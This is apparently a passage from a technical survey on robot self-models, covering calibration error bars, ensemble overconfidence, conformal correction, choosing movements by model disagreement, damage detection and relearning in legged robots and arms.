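In *OmniCalib*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) added known errors to readings from a humanoid robot. Their software estimates each joint's zero offset (a constant error in its angle reading) and gives a standard deviation for the estimate. If the robot's movements provide too little information about a parameter, leaving its estimate too uncertain, the software keeps the value from the design drawings.

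In a test on the 12 leg joints, the software recovered the added offsets fairly closely, with a typical error of 0.063 degrees. But for the two joints that turn the legs inward and outward at the hip, the errors were 0.153 and 0.127 degrees, while the calculated standard deviations were only about 0.024 degrees. Errors of more than five standard deviations should almost never occur, so the calculated standard deviations for those two joints were far too small.

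Lu and colleagues' standard deviations depend on a linear approximation, as Baltazar's did, but removing the approximation doesn't solve the problem. In *Efficiently Improving and Quantifying Robot Accuracy In Situ*, Van Wyk, Falco and Cheok (2019) estimated the zero offsets of a seven-joint arm with the Metropolis algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to the parameters. It accepts every change that improves the fit to the measurements and some that worsen it. Over 200,000 steps, it visits each combination of values roughly in proportion to its probability, and the spread of the visited values gives the error bars. This takes far more calculation than recursive least squares, so it suits occasional recalibration better than an update after every movement.

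Van Wyk and colleagues ran the procedure with two measuring devices. For the last joint, a motion-capture system gave an offset of 0.936 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.039, and a laser tracker gave 1.262 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.026. The joint has only one offset, so at least one of these standard deviations must understate the error. They attribute the difference to the devices themselves and to the positions of the devices' markers on the hand, neither of which the standard deviations accounted for.

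The noise model was also wrong, because it combined every error that the offsets and the placement of the measuring device couldn't explain into one bell curve. Uncertainty about the offsets accounted for only about 15 percent of the arm's remaining error, and the researchers suspect that much of the rest came from wrong link lengths and from bending in the links and joints. A wrong link length causes the same error every time the arm returns to a posture, so it isn't noise. Still, the overall error estimate was fairly close. In 156 new joint configurations, motion capture measured an average error of 1.84 millimeters, compared with a predicted 1.44.

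*Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robot Kinematic Calibration* (Daş, Touma and Burdick, 2024) fits a Gaussian process to the positioning error of a seven-joint arm and uses it to choose the next posture. On a NASA test stand, 20 postures were enough to correct false joint readings that the researchers had introduced. The method estimates where in the workspace the self-model is unreliable, but not which joint is responsible, because the corrected parameters are single values without error bars.

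*Zero-Shot Parameter Learning of Robot Dynamics Using Bayesian Statistics and Prior Knowledge* (2025) treats each mechanical parameter of an industrial arm as uncertain and starts from what engineers already know about it. That knowledge reduces the number of measurements needed, but if the engineers are too sure of a wrong value, the error bars start out too narrow.

### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates model uncertainty by comparing several neural networks trained on the same problem from different random starting points. The networks should agree where there is plenty of data, but may disagree where there is little. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) uses this disagreement as the model uncertainty of a soft robot, whose body is poorly described by joint axes. The drawback is having to train and run every network.

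The disagreement between an ensemble's networks may be far smaller than their actual error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. If the error bars were calibrated, about 68 percent of errors would fall within one standard deviation. Only 16 percent did for predictions one step ahead, and 4.6 percent over a hundred steps, or two seconds of movement. Larger disagreement still tended to accompany larger errors. Over a hundred steps, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

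Ranking uncertainties correctly may be enough to choose the safer of two movements, but calculating a gain also requires their sizes to be right. For predictions one step ahead, the ensemble's standard deviations would have had to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68 percent of the errors. If an overconfident self-model understated the forearm's initial standard deviation of 0.05 meters by the same factor, the gain would fall from 0.86 to 0.13, and even a good measurement would raise the estimate only to 0.308 meters.

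Singh attributes the ensemble's overconfidence partly to the five networks sharing 89 percent of their parameters. An error in the shared part affects all five alike, so it causes no disagreement among them. Another cause is that the published code starts every network's next step from the average of the five predictions, which keeps the predictions from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation over a hundred steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

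Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them the same way on recordings they hadn't seen. The share was 42 percent for networks that shared parameters and 48 percent for fully separate ones. Even separate networks can make the same mistake, for example if they all lack an important input, and their agreement is then misleading.

Another reason the published networks' noise estimates were wrong is that training pushed them toward zero, however noisy the robot's movements were. Each network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the noise. Training draws a random sample from this distribution and penalizes the squared distance between the sample and the actual outcome y. The average penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero. In a test on artificial data with known noise, Singh replaced this penalty with one based on the probability the network assigned to the actual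 outcome, and the estimate came within about 2 percent of the true noise level.

### Correcting the error bars

Conformal prediction can widen error bars without retraining the model. The software tests the model on new movements, finds the margin that 90 percent of the errors stay within, and uses that margin from then on. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) uses such margins instead of a bell curve for a legged robot whose learned motion model has errors that are hard to describe.

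Singh tried a related correction on the ANYmal ensemble, multiplying its standard deviations by a different factor for each number of steps ahead. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to the 68 percent expected from a bell curve. But over a hundred steps, only 84 percent were within two standard deviations, rather than the expected 95. Scaling widens a bell curve without changing its shape, so a robot that relied on the corrected error bars would still underestimate how often very large errors occur.

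How well a margin works also depends on the movements used to set it. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a robot predicted its own movement in slippery corridors. Its uncorrected error bars were much too narrow in conditions outside the training data, and a standard conformal correction was too cautious in familiar conditions. Corrections that adapted to local conditions reached the 90 percent target in both. In unfamiliar conditions, the predicted regions were only 10 to 16 percent larger than the smallest regions that would have met the target.

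An overall score of 90 percent can therefore hide serious errors. An arm's intervals could be too wide in ordinary postures and too narrow when the elbow is fully bent, yet still contain the true value 90 percent of the time overall. Checking each posture or parameter separately helps reveal such errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) does this for the six numbers that describe a sensor's position and orientation. On one driving dataset, the intervals for position were very well calibrated, but some of those for orientation were slightly off.

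## Choosing movements that separate rival body models

A robot can choose a useful next movement without calibrated error bars. If several body models fit its recordings about equally well, it can perform a movement whose result they predict differently, which will show that at least some of them are wrong. The four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006 chose movements this way. They presented it as the first physical machine to work out the arrangement of its own parts with little prior knowledge, and it learned to move again after losing part of a leg.

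### How the robot tested its models

The robot had a main body, four upper legs and four lower legs. Eight motorized joints moved the leg parts, and two tilt sensors measured how far the main body leaned left or right and forward or back. The joints also had angle sensors, but the software used them only to check that the motors had reached the commanded positions. The software had to infer from the tilt measurements how the parts were connected.

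Each run started with a random movement. The software then fitted 15 candidate bodies to the resulting tilts. Each candidate was a physical simulation with its own arrangement of the eight parts. Next, the software searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most. The robot performed that movement, and the software refitted the candidates to all the tilts recorded so far. After 16 rounds, it kept the candidate that fitted best.

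The researchers wanted to keep the number of movements low. In Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, Bongard says that a damaged planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of attempts, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The article also reports that the researchers allowed 20 minutes between movements, so 16 movements took about five hours.

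*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009) gives more detail on how a later version chose its movements. The robot could make 36 movements, each turning one or two leg parts 30 degrees down and the rest 30 degrees up. For every movement the robot hadn't yet tried, the software calculated the variance of the left-right tilts predicted by the 15 candidate models, and the variance of their predicted forward-back tilts. Larger variances raised a movement's score. The score fell if slightly altered copies of the models gave very different predictions from the originals, because such movements can make a good model look bad. For example, when the robot balances on two opposite legs, a nearly correct model may predict that it tips over although the real robot stays level.

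The software in this version started out knowing the number of parts, the shape and mass of each one, that they joined at right angles, and which way each motor turned. So the robot was working out how known parts fit together. A person measured the robot's tilt by hand, to a tenth of a degree.

### An example with two bodies

Suppose only two candidates are left, A and B. They are identical except that part 5, a leg part, is on the left side in A and on the right side in B. Pushing a part down lifts its side of the main body.

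| Movement | Tilt if A is right | Tilt if B is right | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the front leg down | 10° backward | 10° backward | 0 |
| Push part 5 down | 12° to the right | 12° to the left | 144 |

The robot would learn nothing about part 5 by pushing the front leg down, however precisely it measured the tilt. If it pushes part 5 down instead and tilts 11 degrees to the right, model A's prediction is off by 1 degree and model B's by 23.

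The software can calculate the variance before the robot moves because the variance depends only on the models' predictions. For the same reason, it can miss errors that the models share. If A and B both had a rear leg in the same wrong place, they would make the same predictions for every movement of that leg, and the variance would not lead the software to test it.

### The comparison with random movements

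Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared their method with two simpler ones. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and the software fitted the candidate bodies to all the results at the end. In the other, the software refitted the candidates after every movement but still chose the movements at random. Each method had 30 runs before the damage and 30 after it, with 16 movements and roughly 250,000 to 300,000 simulations of candidates per run.

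| | Random, fitted at the end | Random, refitted each time | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Before the damage, refitting after every random movement made little difference, so the benefit came from choosing the movements. With 30 runs per method, the difference between 13 and 8 successes could easily be chance. The difference in average error is much harder to explain by chance, since the errors had standard deviations of only 1.2 to 1.5 centimeters. But even the best method got the arrangement wrong in 17 of 30 runs.

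The damage test was easier in one respect, because after the researchers removed part of a leg, the software kept the arrangement of parts it had already inferred and searched only over limb sizes. It could detect that a leg had become shorter, but not that a part had moved. Every run also started from the same model of the intact robot, which the researchers had picked from the 30 earlier runs with chosen movements.

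### Disagreement and real error

To pick that model, the researchers needed a sign of accuracy that the robot could calculate without knowing its true body. The robot could measure how much its candidate models disagreed. Across the 30 runs with chosen movements, this disagreement had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.425 with real error (P < 0.02).

Given the P value, the relationship is unlikely to be pure chance, but 30 runs are too few to show precisely how strong it is. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval for the correlation of about 0.07 to 0.68. If both quantities roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.425 means that in about 65 percent of pairs of runs, the run whose candidates agree more also has the more accurate model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

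Agreement is a good enough basis for choosing among runs when nothing better is available. The researchers took the run with the most agreement and used its best model for everything that followed. They chose from 30 runs of 16 movements each, or 480 movements if the runs shared no recordings, so the often-repeated figure of 16 is too low for the whole demonstration.

The correlation doesn't justify converting disagreement into centimeters of error, or treating a model as correct once disagreement falls below some level. It also compares only finished runs, so it doesn't show that disagreement follows the error from moment to moment within one run, which is closer to what TRACKING requires. Disagreement wouldn't rise when a leg broke, because the software compares the candidates only with each other, and their agreement wouldn't change until the robot moved again. In the 2006 design, unexpected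 sensor readings or an outside signal restarted the modeling.

A rank correlation can also come from some third quantity. In the ANYmal ensemble, for instance, predictions further ahead have larger errors, so the number of steps ahead is enough to rank the errors roughly. Singh found that disagreement ranked them better than the step number did. For the 2006 robot, the obvious alternative to disagreement was how well the candidate models fitted the recorded tilts, which was also available to the robot. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson don't report whether disagreement was a better guide to error than this fit.

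### Walking with a single model

Once the robot started planning how to walk, the software used only the best-fitting candidate and no longer considered disagreement between candidates. It searched for a gait that moved this simulated body forward, repeating the search 30 times from different random starting points, and the real robot then tried all 30 gaits. Unlike 30 random movement patterns, these gaits generally moved the robot forward, but the distances differed from the predicted ones. The researchers attributed the differences mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. According to Scientific American, the intact robot threw its body forward somewhat like an inchworm, and the damaged one hobbled.

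The robot used its uncertainty about its body for learning, but that uncertainty had no effect on its walking. A more cautious planner could have preferred gaits that worked in several of the candidate bodies.

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, another group, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), adapted the method to a six-legged robot with 18 joints. They ran it five times each with an unpowered leg, a shortened leg and a missing leg, and it never found a working gait. Some of the models got the robot's body wrong. In other cases the gait worked in simulation but made the real robot fall or walk backward. A run took about 250 minutes, nearly all of it computing.

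Koos and colleagues also object that the method chooses movements without considering the task, so the robot may use its few tests on parts of the body that hardly matter for walking. They say an external camera measured the 2006 robot's orientation, whereas the original description mentions two tilt sensors. If they are right, noisier readings from onboard sensors could have made the body harder to infer.

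### Disagreement in later research

The idea of testing where models disagree comes from query by committee, a method that H. Sebastian Seung and colleagues published in 1992 for choosing which examples a learning program should have labeled. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained an ensemble of five neural networks as forward models and used the variance of their predictions as the agent's reward, so the agent learned to seek out situations its models couldn't yet predict.

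Earlier curious agents were often rewarded for prediction error, which can keep them repeating actions with random outcomes. If a command moves a foot either one or five centimeters with equal probability, a network that predicts the average is wrong by two centimeters every time, and an agent rewarded for error would repeat the command forever. Pathak and colleagues instead rewarded disagreement among five networks. With enough data, all five predict the same average, so the disagreement disappears and the agent moves on. But Pathak and colleagues ran their experiments mostly on video games, navigation and object handling, where the models covered the surroundings as much as any body, so the disagreement wouldn't pass SUBJECT.

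*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* is a closer successor to the 2006 robot, because its ensemble mainly models the robot's own movement. Random commands to a simulated soft arm tended to cancel out and leave it near its resting shape. Exploration driven by disagreement reduced the model's average squared error about 4.6-fold, and random exploration still did worse on a distant target even with five times as much data. The planner was deliberately optimistic. It assumed the arm would behave in whichever way, within the model's error bars, led to the most uncertain states.

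On a real arm driven by air pressure, random movements worked as well as movements chosen by model disagreement for a nearby target, but disagreement worked better near the edge of the arm's reach. This comparison used only three runs per method. The advantage seems to depend on whether random movement already reaches the postures that matter. The model can also learn effects of the surroundings, since a simulated arm that explored next to an obstacle learned how its body bent on contact.

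In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) chose movements with a calculation around a single estimate of the body instead of comparing rival models. Their software estimates a legged robot's mass, how that mass is distributed and how the motors behave. It then looks for walking commands with high Fisher information, which measures how much the robot's movement would change if those parameters were slightly different. It does this by minimizing the trace of the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which is a lower limit on the total variance of any unbiased estimate of the parameters. This is close to how Baltazar chose its postures.

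Fisher information depends on the true parameters, so the software uses an estimate from an initial round of hand-designed movements instead. It explores by sending commands to an existing walking policy, because controlling the motors directly could produce erratic behavior. Controllers trained with the resulting parameters outperformed the alternatives by 42 to 63 percent on the researchers' locomotion tasks.

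Another approach is to reward learning progress. In *Active exploration for body model learning through self-touch on a humanoid robot*, Gama, Shcherban and colleagues (2020) had a simulated humanoid learn to touch sensors on its own skin. Random arm movements almost never touched the torso. The robot made far more contacts when it picked a spot on its skin and tried to reach it, favoring areas where its accuracy was changing fastest.

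Researchers are still refining disagreement as a reward. *CIG* (2026) uses the same kind of ensemble but reduces the reward for a step in a planned sequence if earlier steps would already have provided the same information. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that when models predict a compressed internal state instead of sensor readings, their disagreement can stop reflecting the accumulated error over long predictions.

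### The return to random movement

Work on the best-known visual self-models mostly went back to random or scripted movement, even though Lipson co-wrote several of the papers. Chen and colleagues' arm moved at random both when it first learned its shape and when it relearned it after damage. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, collected 12,000 images by motor babbling over joint angles spaced nine degrees apart. Chen and Tan used a fixed procedure that turned one joint at a time.

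Each of these methods fits a single model, so the software has no rival predictions to compare. Collecting random data is also quick and safe for an arm bolted to a table, which can't fall over. The 2006 robot waited 20 minutes between movements, while Chen and colleagues' arm recorded a new posture about every eight seconds, or 150 in the same time. Choosing a movement takes much less time on today's faster computers, but it still helps mainly when each movement is slow or risky, or when random commands rarely reach the postures the robot needs to learn about.

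## Detecting damage and relearning the body

A self-model trained on many readings is slow to change, which is a problem when the body breaks. To recover, a robot has to notice that its predictions are failing and work out whether its body, a sensor or the surroundings changed. It then has to relearn the parts of the model that are wrong and resume its task.

### The forearm after a break

In the earlier forearm example, the self-model's standard deviation started at 50 millimeters and the camera's was 20 millimeters. Suppose the estimated length has settled at 0.36 meters after 50 readings, and then 10 centimeters of the forearm break off. Just before the break, the self-model's precision is 400 + 50 × 2,500 = 125,400, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 millimeters.

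The next reading is about 100 millimeters shorter than predicted. The gain is only 2,500 / (125,400 + 2,500) = 0.02, so the estimate moves by 2 millimeters. Correcting half the error takes about 50 readings, and correcting 90 percent takes about 450, while the standard deviation keeps shrinking.

Yet the first reading already showed that something had changed. Given the combined uncertainty of the model and camera, a typical gap would be 20 millimeters, and this one was about five times as large. If errors follow a bell curve, noise alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million readings. If the software responds by restoring the initial standard deviation of 50 millimeters, the gain returns to 0.86 and the same reading corrects the estimate by 86 millimeters at once.

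| Readings after the break | Remaining error, nothing reset (standard deviation) | Remaining error, uncertainty restored (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 mm (2.8 mm) | 14 mm (19 mm) |
| 10 | 83 mm (2.6 mm) | 2 mm (6.3 mm) |
| 50 | 50 mm (2.0 mm) | 0.3 mm (2.8 mm) |

Camera noise would scatter the actual errors around these averages. Without the reset, the self-model's error after 50 readings is still 25 times its own standard deviation. With the reset, the error bars are accurate from the first reading on. The ordinary update only raises confidence in the self-model, so the robot also needs a way to lower it.

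### Noticing that predictions fail

If noise in one reading triggers a false alarm and a reset, the robot loses most of the benefit of its 50 earlier readings. The standard deviation of its estimate after that reading is 19 millimeters instead of 2.8. With a threshold of three standard deviations, noise sets off the alarm about once every 370 readings, or every six minutes at one reading per second. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small changes. If only 2 centimeters of the forearm had broken off, the first reading would have been one standard deviation from the prediction, well within the threshold.

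Adding up evidence over time helps with both problems. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used an old statistical test called CUSUM. At each step, the software calculates how many standard deviations the prediction error is above its recent average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Ordinary noise averages out, and the subtraction brings the total back down. A lasting change raises the total until it passes 8 and triggers the alarm. If we apply the same rule to the forearm and ignore noise, a 10-centimeter break triggers the alarm at the second reading, and a 2-centimeter break triggers it after about 27.

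Yang tested this on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program that trains its policy inside a world model, which is a forward model of both the agent's body and its surroundings. The world model's prediction error drifts while the agent is still learning, so the software compares each value with the latest hundred instead of a fixed standard. It checked the error every hundred frames. In three runs, it raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity suddenly doubled, or about two to ten checks, with no false alarms beforehand.

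A robot can also miss a change in its body if it averages its prediction errors. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used DreamerV3 to drive a real one-tenth-scale model car. The software predicted 15 steps ahead, averaged the errors over everything it predicted about the car's state, and raised an alarm when the average went beyond three standard deviations. When the researchers put socks on the rear wheels, the car began to spin out in corners and its reward fell by about 20 percent, but the average error hardly rose. The error in the predicted turning speed had jumped, and averaging it with the other errors hid the jump. The software also monitored the reward, which gave it another way to detect the change. Averaging could hide a broken joint on a robot with many joints in the same way.

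### Body, sensor or surroundings

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. If the camera had slipped by 10 centimeters, the first reading could have been the same as with a broken forearm, and after a reset the software would have learned the wrong forearm length. Readings in other postures can distinguish the two causes. A slipped camera shifts every reading by the same distance in the same direction, while a shorter forearm shifts the hand toward the elbow, so the direction of the shift changes as the forearm turns.

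*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes in a robot's body are generally hard to detect because a worn motor or a new payload gives no explicit signal, and the measurements that could reveal the change come from the same body that has changed. The survey also finds that existing systems usually handle one kind of change at a time, whereas a working robot may face several at once.

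Domberg and Schildbach's car doesn't distinguish changes in its body from changes in its surroundings. The socks changed the car, but a slippery floor would have had much the same effect, and the software would have retrained the whole world model in either case. This may be good enough for getting around the track again, but it is wasteful if the car is only crossing a wet patch, because the model will be wrong again once the car is back on dry floor.

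Robots can perform better when they distinguish between the causes of a change in how they move. The humanoid survey describes SplitAdapter, a method for load-carrying robots that estimates the object's mass separately from changes in the robot's own dynamics. In a test with a 6-kilogram load, outside the range used in training, SplitAdapter completed 93.3 percent of tasks, while a version that combined both influences in one estimate completed 60 percent.

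Camera noise can also look like damage. *Robust Visual Embodiment* tested the single-camera self-model of Hu, Lin and Lipson on images with added blur, black and white specks, or grain. Each kind of noise raised the self-model's error three- to fivefold, although nothing was wrong with the arm. A robot that monitored only the mismatch between predicted and real images could therefore mistake a dirty lens for a bent link. Filtering the images brought the error almost back to normal, but the researchers had matched each filter to the noise they had added. A robot would first have to identify the noise.

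Cluttered backgrounds did even more harm. The original method finds the arm by its color. Against leaves, pigeons or a busy laboratory, its outlines had an overlap score of only 0.15 to 0.25 with the true ones. A network trained to recognize the robot scored 0.67 to 0.71.

### Finding a missing leg from the body's tilt

Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) diagnose damage much more explicitly in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, using a six-legged robot with a single cheap motion sensor on its main body. Their software detects damage without a self-model. A healthy robot's tilt varies by less than 5 degrees over half a second of walking, so the software reports damage if the variation stays above 5 degrees for two seconds.

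The diagnosis does need a model. Each leg has three links, and the software describes the body with 18 numbers, 1 for each link that is present and 0 for each that is missing. A link cannot remain if the one above it is gone, so each leg has four possible states and the robot has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible bodies. Simulating them all would take too long, so a genetic algorithm starts with ten random bodies and, in each of 20 generations, keeps the better half and replaces the rest with altered versions. It scores each body by simulating five seconds of walking and comparing the simulated tilt and heading with the recorded ones. Before the comparison, a filter removes fast vibrations and aligns the simulated and recorded data in time.

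The software identified the damaged legs correctly in 16 of 18 tests and took about nine and a half minutes on average. Both errors occurred with a single damaged leg, where it tended to flag both that leg and a healthy leg that steps at the same time. It was less reliable at estimating how much of a leg was missing, because a stump that never reaches the ground has little effect on the body's tilt.

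Bongard's damaged robot searched for movements that would help show which of its candidate body models was correct. Farghdani and colleagues' robot keeps walking with its usual gait, since unusual movements might damage it further. That is a sensible precaution, but the robot still cannot tell how much of a damaged leg is left. Pressing each leg against the ground in turn would probably show this.

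The method also found damage on a 7-degree slope covered with sand and rocks, which the simulation left out. However, none of the 18 tests used an intact robot, so they don't establish whether the software would wrongly report damage if only the ground had changed. The researchers also exclude faulty sensors.

The researchers repeated each search ten times on the same recording. In one case with two missing legs, eight searches gave the same answer, and the other two differed only in how much of one damaged leg remained. The searches disagreed where the recording contained the least information, so their disagreement might have served as a rough measure of uncertainty. The researchers used the repeated searches only to pick the most frequent answer.

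### Relearning and forgetting

The software keeps the forearm's old readings only as a single number, the precision, and can lower that number to give them less weight. A neural network usually trains on stored recordings, and after damage most of these describe the old body. Yang compared three ways to handle this. One agent kept training on all its data. Another restarted the part of its world model that predicts movement. The third kept its world model but cut its stored data from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000, so that new recordings soon replaced the old ones. The table gives the average reward per episode.

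| Response | Doubled gravity, first 30,000 frames | Doubled gravity, next 60,000 | Halved motor strength, first 30,000 frames | Halved motor strength, next 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all data | 268 | 256 | 172 | 173 |
| Restart the prediction model | 171 | 441 | 183 | 440 |
| Discard old data | 323 | 459 | 278 | 467 |

The agent that kept everything never recovered. Agents that discarded data improved faster than those that restarted the model, but the two ended up about equal. None of the agents came close to the reward of roughly 900 they earned before the change. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so it isn't clear how well the result would hold for others.

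With gravity only 1.5 times as strong, the ranking reversed because much of the old experience was still valid. The agent that kept its data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its data leveled off at about 716. Confidence should therefore fall more after a larger change, which Yang suggests but didn't test. For the forearm, the software could raise the model's variance just enough to make the observed gap typical. A gap of 30 millimeters would then give a standard deviation of 22 millimeters and a gain of 0.56, and a gap of 100 millimeters would give a gain of 0.96.

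Domberg and Schildbach left out all data from before the alarm. In one of their simulations, the motors in one hind leg of an ANYmal robot dropped to a third of their speed. The robot tripped and sometimes fell, but on average it walked steadily again after 5,000 steps, or about four minutes. The software stops relearning once the prediction errors, the reward and several internal training measures have all settled. In one failed run they never settled, and the software ended the attempt.

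To test relearning with a camera, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of their robot arm with a bent 3D-printed one. The self-model's predicted images no longer matched the camera images. They continued training the old model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its predictions moved back toward the camera images. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Hu imagines a household robot that bends its arm on the furniture, detects the damage and keeps working.

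The experiment only partly supports that account. The researchers measured recovery by comparing images because they had no direct measurement of the real arm's three-dimensional shape. Chen and Tan's simulated models had shown that a good match between images doesn't guarantee an accurate hand position. Hu and colleagues' self-model also doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so the robot can't use it to determine whether 100 new images were enough.

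### Preparing for damage in advance

Relearning is faster if the model has already learned what damage does. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft wrist from six plastic lattice cylinders. An architected material's mechanical behavior depends heavily on its designed structure, so cutting one strut weakens a cylinder without disabling it. A camera inside the wrist measures how the cylinders have deformed, and a neural network uses these measurements to estimate the forces and torques on the wrist.

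The researchers trained the network on cylinders they had cut or burned in known places. They then derived 30 sets of predictions from it, each for a different typical state of damage. After new damage, the network stays fixed, and the software finds the weighted mixture of the 30 predictions that best fits a minute of measured forces. The calculation takes 4.5 seconds. In tests on single cylinders, this reduced the error by an average of 87 percent.

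The researchers then mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch alone. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, the arm lost contact with the surface, but the new mixture restored contact to 85 percent of the path, averaged over three trials. The method needs true force values to learn from, either from a separate sensor or from a known weight. Repairs also require relearning, since cylinders mended with glue were about 9 percent stiffer or softer than before.

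The 30 predictions differ by design, although they resemble those of an ensemble. The software uses only their mixture and doesn't treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty about the damage.

Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, try to adapt to damage without driving the broken vehicle to collect new data. Their forward model of a vehicle takes a verbal description of the damage, such as a puncture in the front right tire, as an extra input. During training in a driving simulator, the software learned to represent descriptions similarly if the damaged vehicles moved similarly. For instance, a broken axle and a snapped half-shaft sound different but have the same effect. A new description changes the model's predictions immediately.

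The model's average squared error over the next half second was 0.50, which is 81 percent lower than the 2.59 of an existing adaptive model that had trained on healthy vehicles and was tested without new data. But the damage descriptions seem to account for little of this improvement. On undamaged vehicles, the new model's error was still 78 percent lower. Wrong descriptions also raised the error only slightly. For vehicles with a broken axle, it was 0.28 with the correct description and 0.29 with one that reported no damage. The model also receives the last two seconds of movement, which may be enough to infer most of the damage.

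The description comes from an outside monitoring system, so the vehicle doesn't diagnose itself. The model also predicts a single path without error bars, so its predictions look equally definite whether the diagnosis is certain or doubtful.

### Recovery without a new body model

A robot can also skip the diagnosis and look for a movement that still works. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did this with a six-legged robot. Before any damage, their software searched a simulation of the intact robot for fast gaits of many kinds, sorted by the fraction of time each leg touches the ground. The search ran 40 million simulated trials in about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, with a predicted speed for each.

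The predictions come from a simulation, so the software initially treats them all as uncertain. After damage, the robot tries the most promising gait and measures its real speed. A Gaussian process then estimates how far off the predictions for the other gaits are, assuming that similar gaits have similar errors. For example, if a gait with a predicted speed of 0.30 meters per second reaches only 0.05, the prediction for a similar gait with a correlation of 0.8 drops by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, say from 0.28 to 0.08. For a very different gait with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction drops only from 0.25 to about 0.23, and the uncertainty stays almost as high as before. The robot favors gaits with a high predicted speed or high uncertainty, so it tries the very different gait next. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

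The researchers shortened a leg, cut its power, removed it, or removed two legs. A standard gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 meters per second but the damaged robot at only about 0.04. The search typically found a gait of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second in about a minute, after eight trials. With one leg missing, many of the gaits that still worked hardly used that leg, although the software did not represent its absence. The same approach let a robot arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin despite 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually within 30 seconds.

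The search requires no information about what changed, so it also works when the surroundings change. The simulated robot adapted to slopes this way. The map is essential. When the software searched the 36 gait settings directly, without the map, it found nothing that worked.

Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, tested how well a search can restore a damaged robot's performance without such a map. The robots were simulated soft bodies of up to 25 blocks, and a fifth of each body's actuators stopped working. The software could change only the timing of the actuators. It had nine trials, three at preset distances from the old gait and six chosen by a Gaussian process. In the main test it improved 69 of 75 bodies, compared with 27 for random search. It recovered about 66 percent of the total lost reward, though the median body regained only 42 percent of what it had lost.

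These robots could never end up worse off, because the software kept the old gait whenever no trial beat it. They also moved using simple repeating signals, which are probably easier to search than the hexapod's gaits. Zhang then swapped out parts of the search method to find out which ones mattered, but the results were inconclusive. So the benchmark supports using a model to guide the search, but it doesn't establish that the method works because of the uncertainty estimate.

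### What a self-model adds

If a robot only needs to walk again soon, searching for a gait directly may be better than learning a new self-model. Cully and colleagues' robot was walking after about a minute, while Farghdani and colleagues' software took more than nine minutes just to identify the damaged legs. These were different robots, but Koos and colleagues' unsuccessful trials of the 2006 self-modeling method on a hexapod are further evidence for searching directly.

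The search still depends on a body model. Cully and colleagues' map comes from a simulator of the intact robot, which engineers normally write. The researchers point out that a robot could instead learn the simulator, as Bongard's robot did. The robot could then use this self-model to produce the map before any damage and search the map afterward.

A working gait also contains little information that is useful for other tasks. A hexapod that has learned to limp forward still has no estimate of where its shortened leg ends, which it would need to step over a gap. Avtges and colleagues similarly argue that a method that adjusts only the behavior of their robotic wrist can't restore its sense of force, because estimating force requires a model of how the damaged material responds.

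Trial and error can also wear out a damaged body. Of the 69 soft robots that Zhang's search improved, 50 deformed more with the new gait than with the old one, though usually only a little. A self-model lets a robot reject some harmful movements before trying them, provided the model already includes the damage. The robot also has to move its damaged body to collect the data for updating the model.

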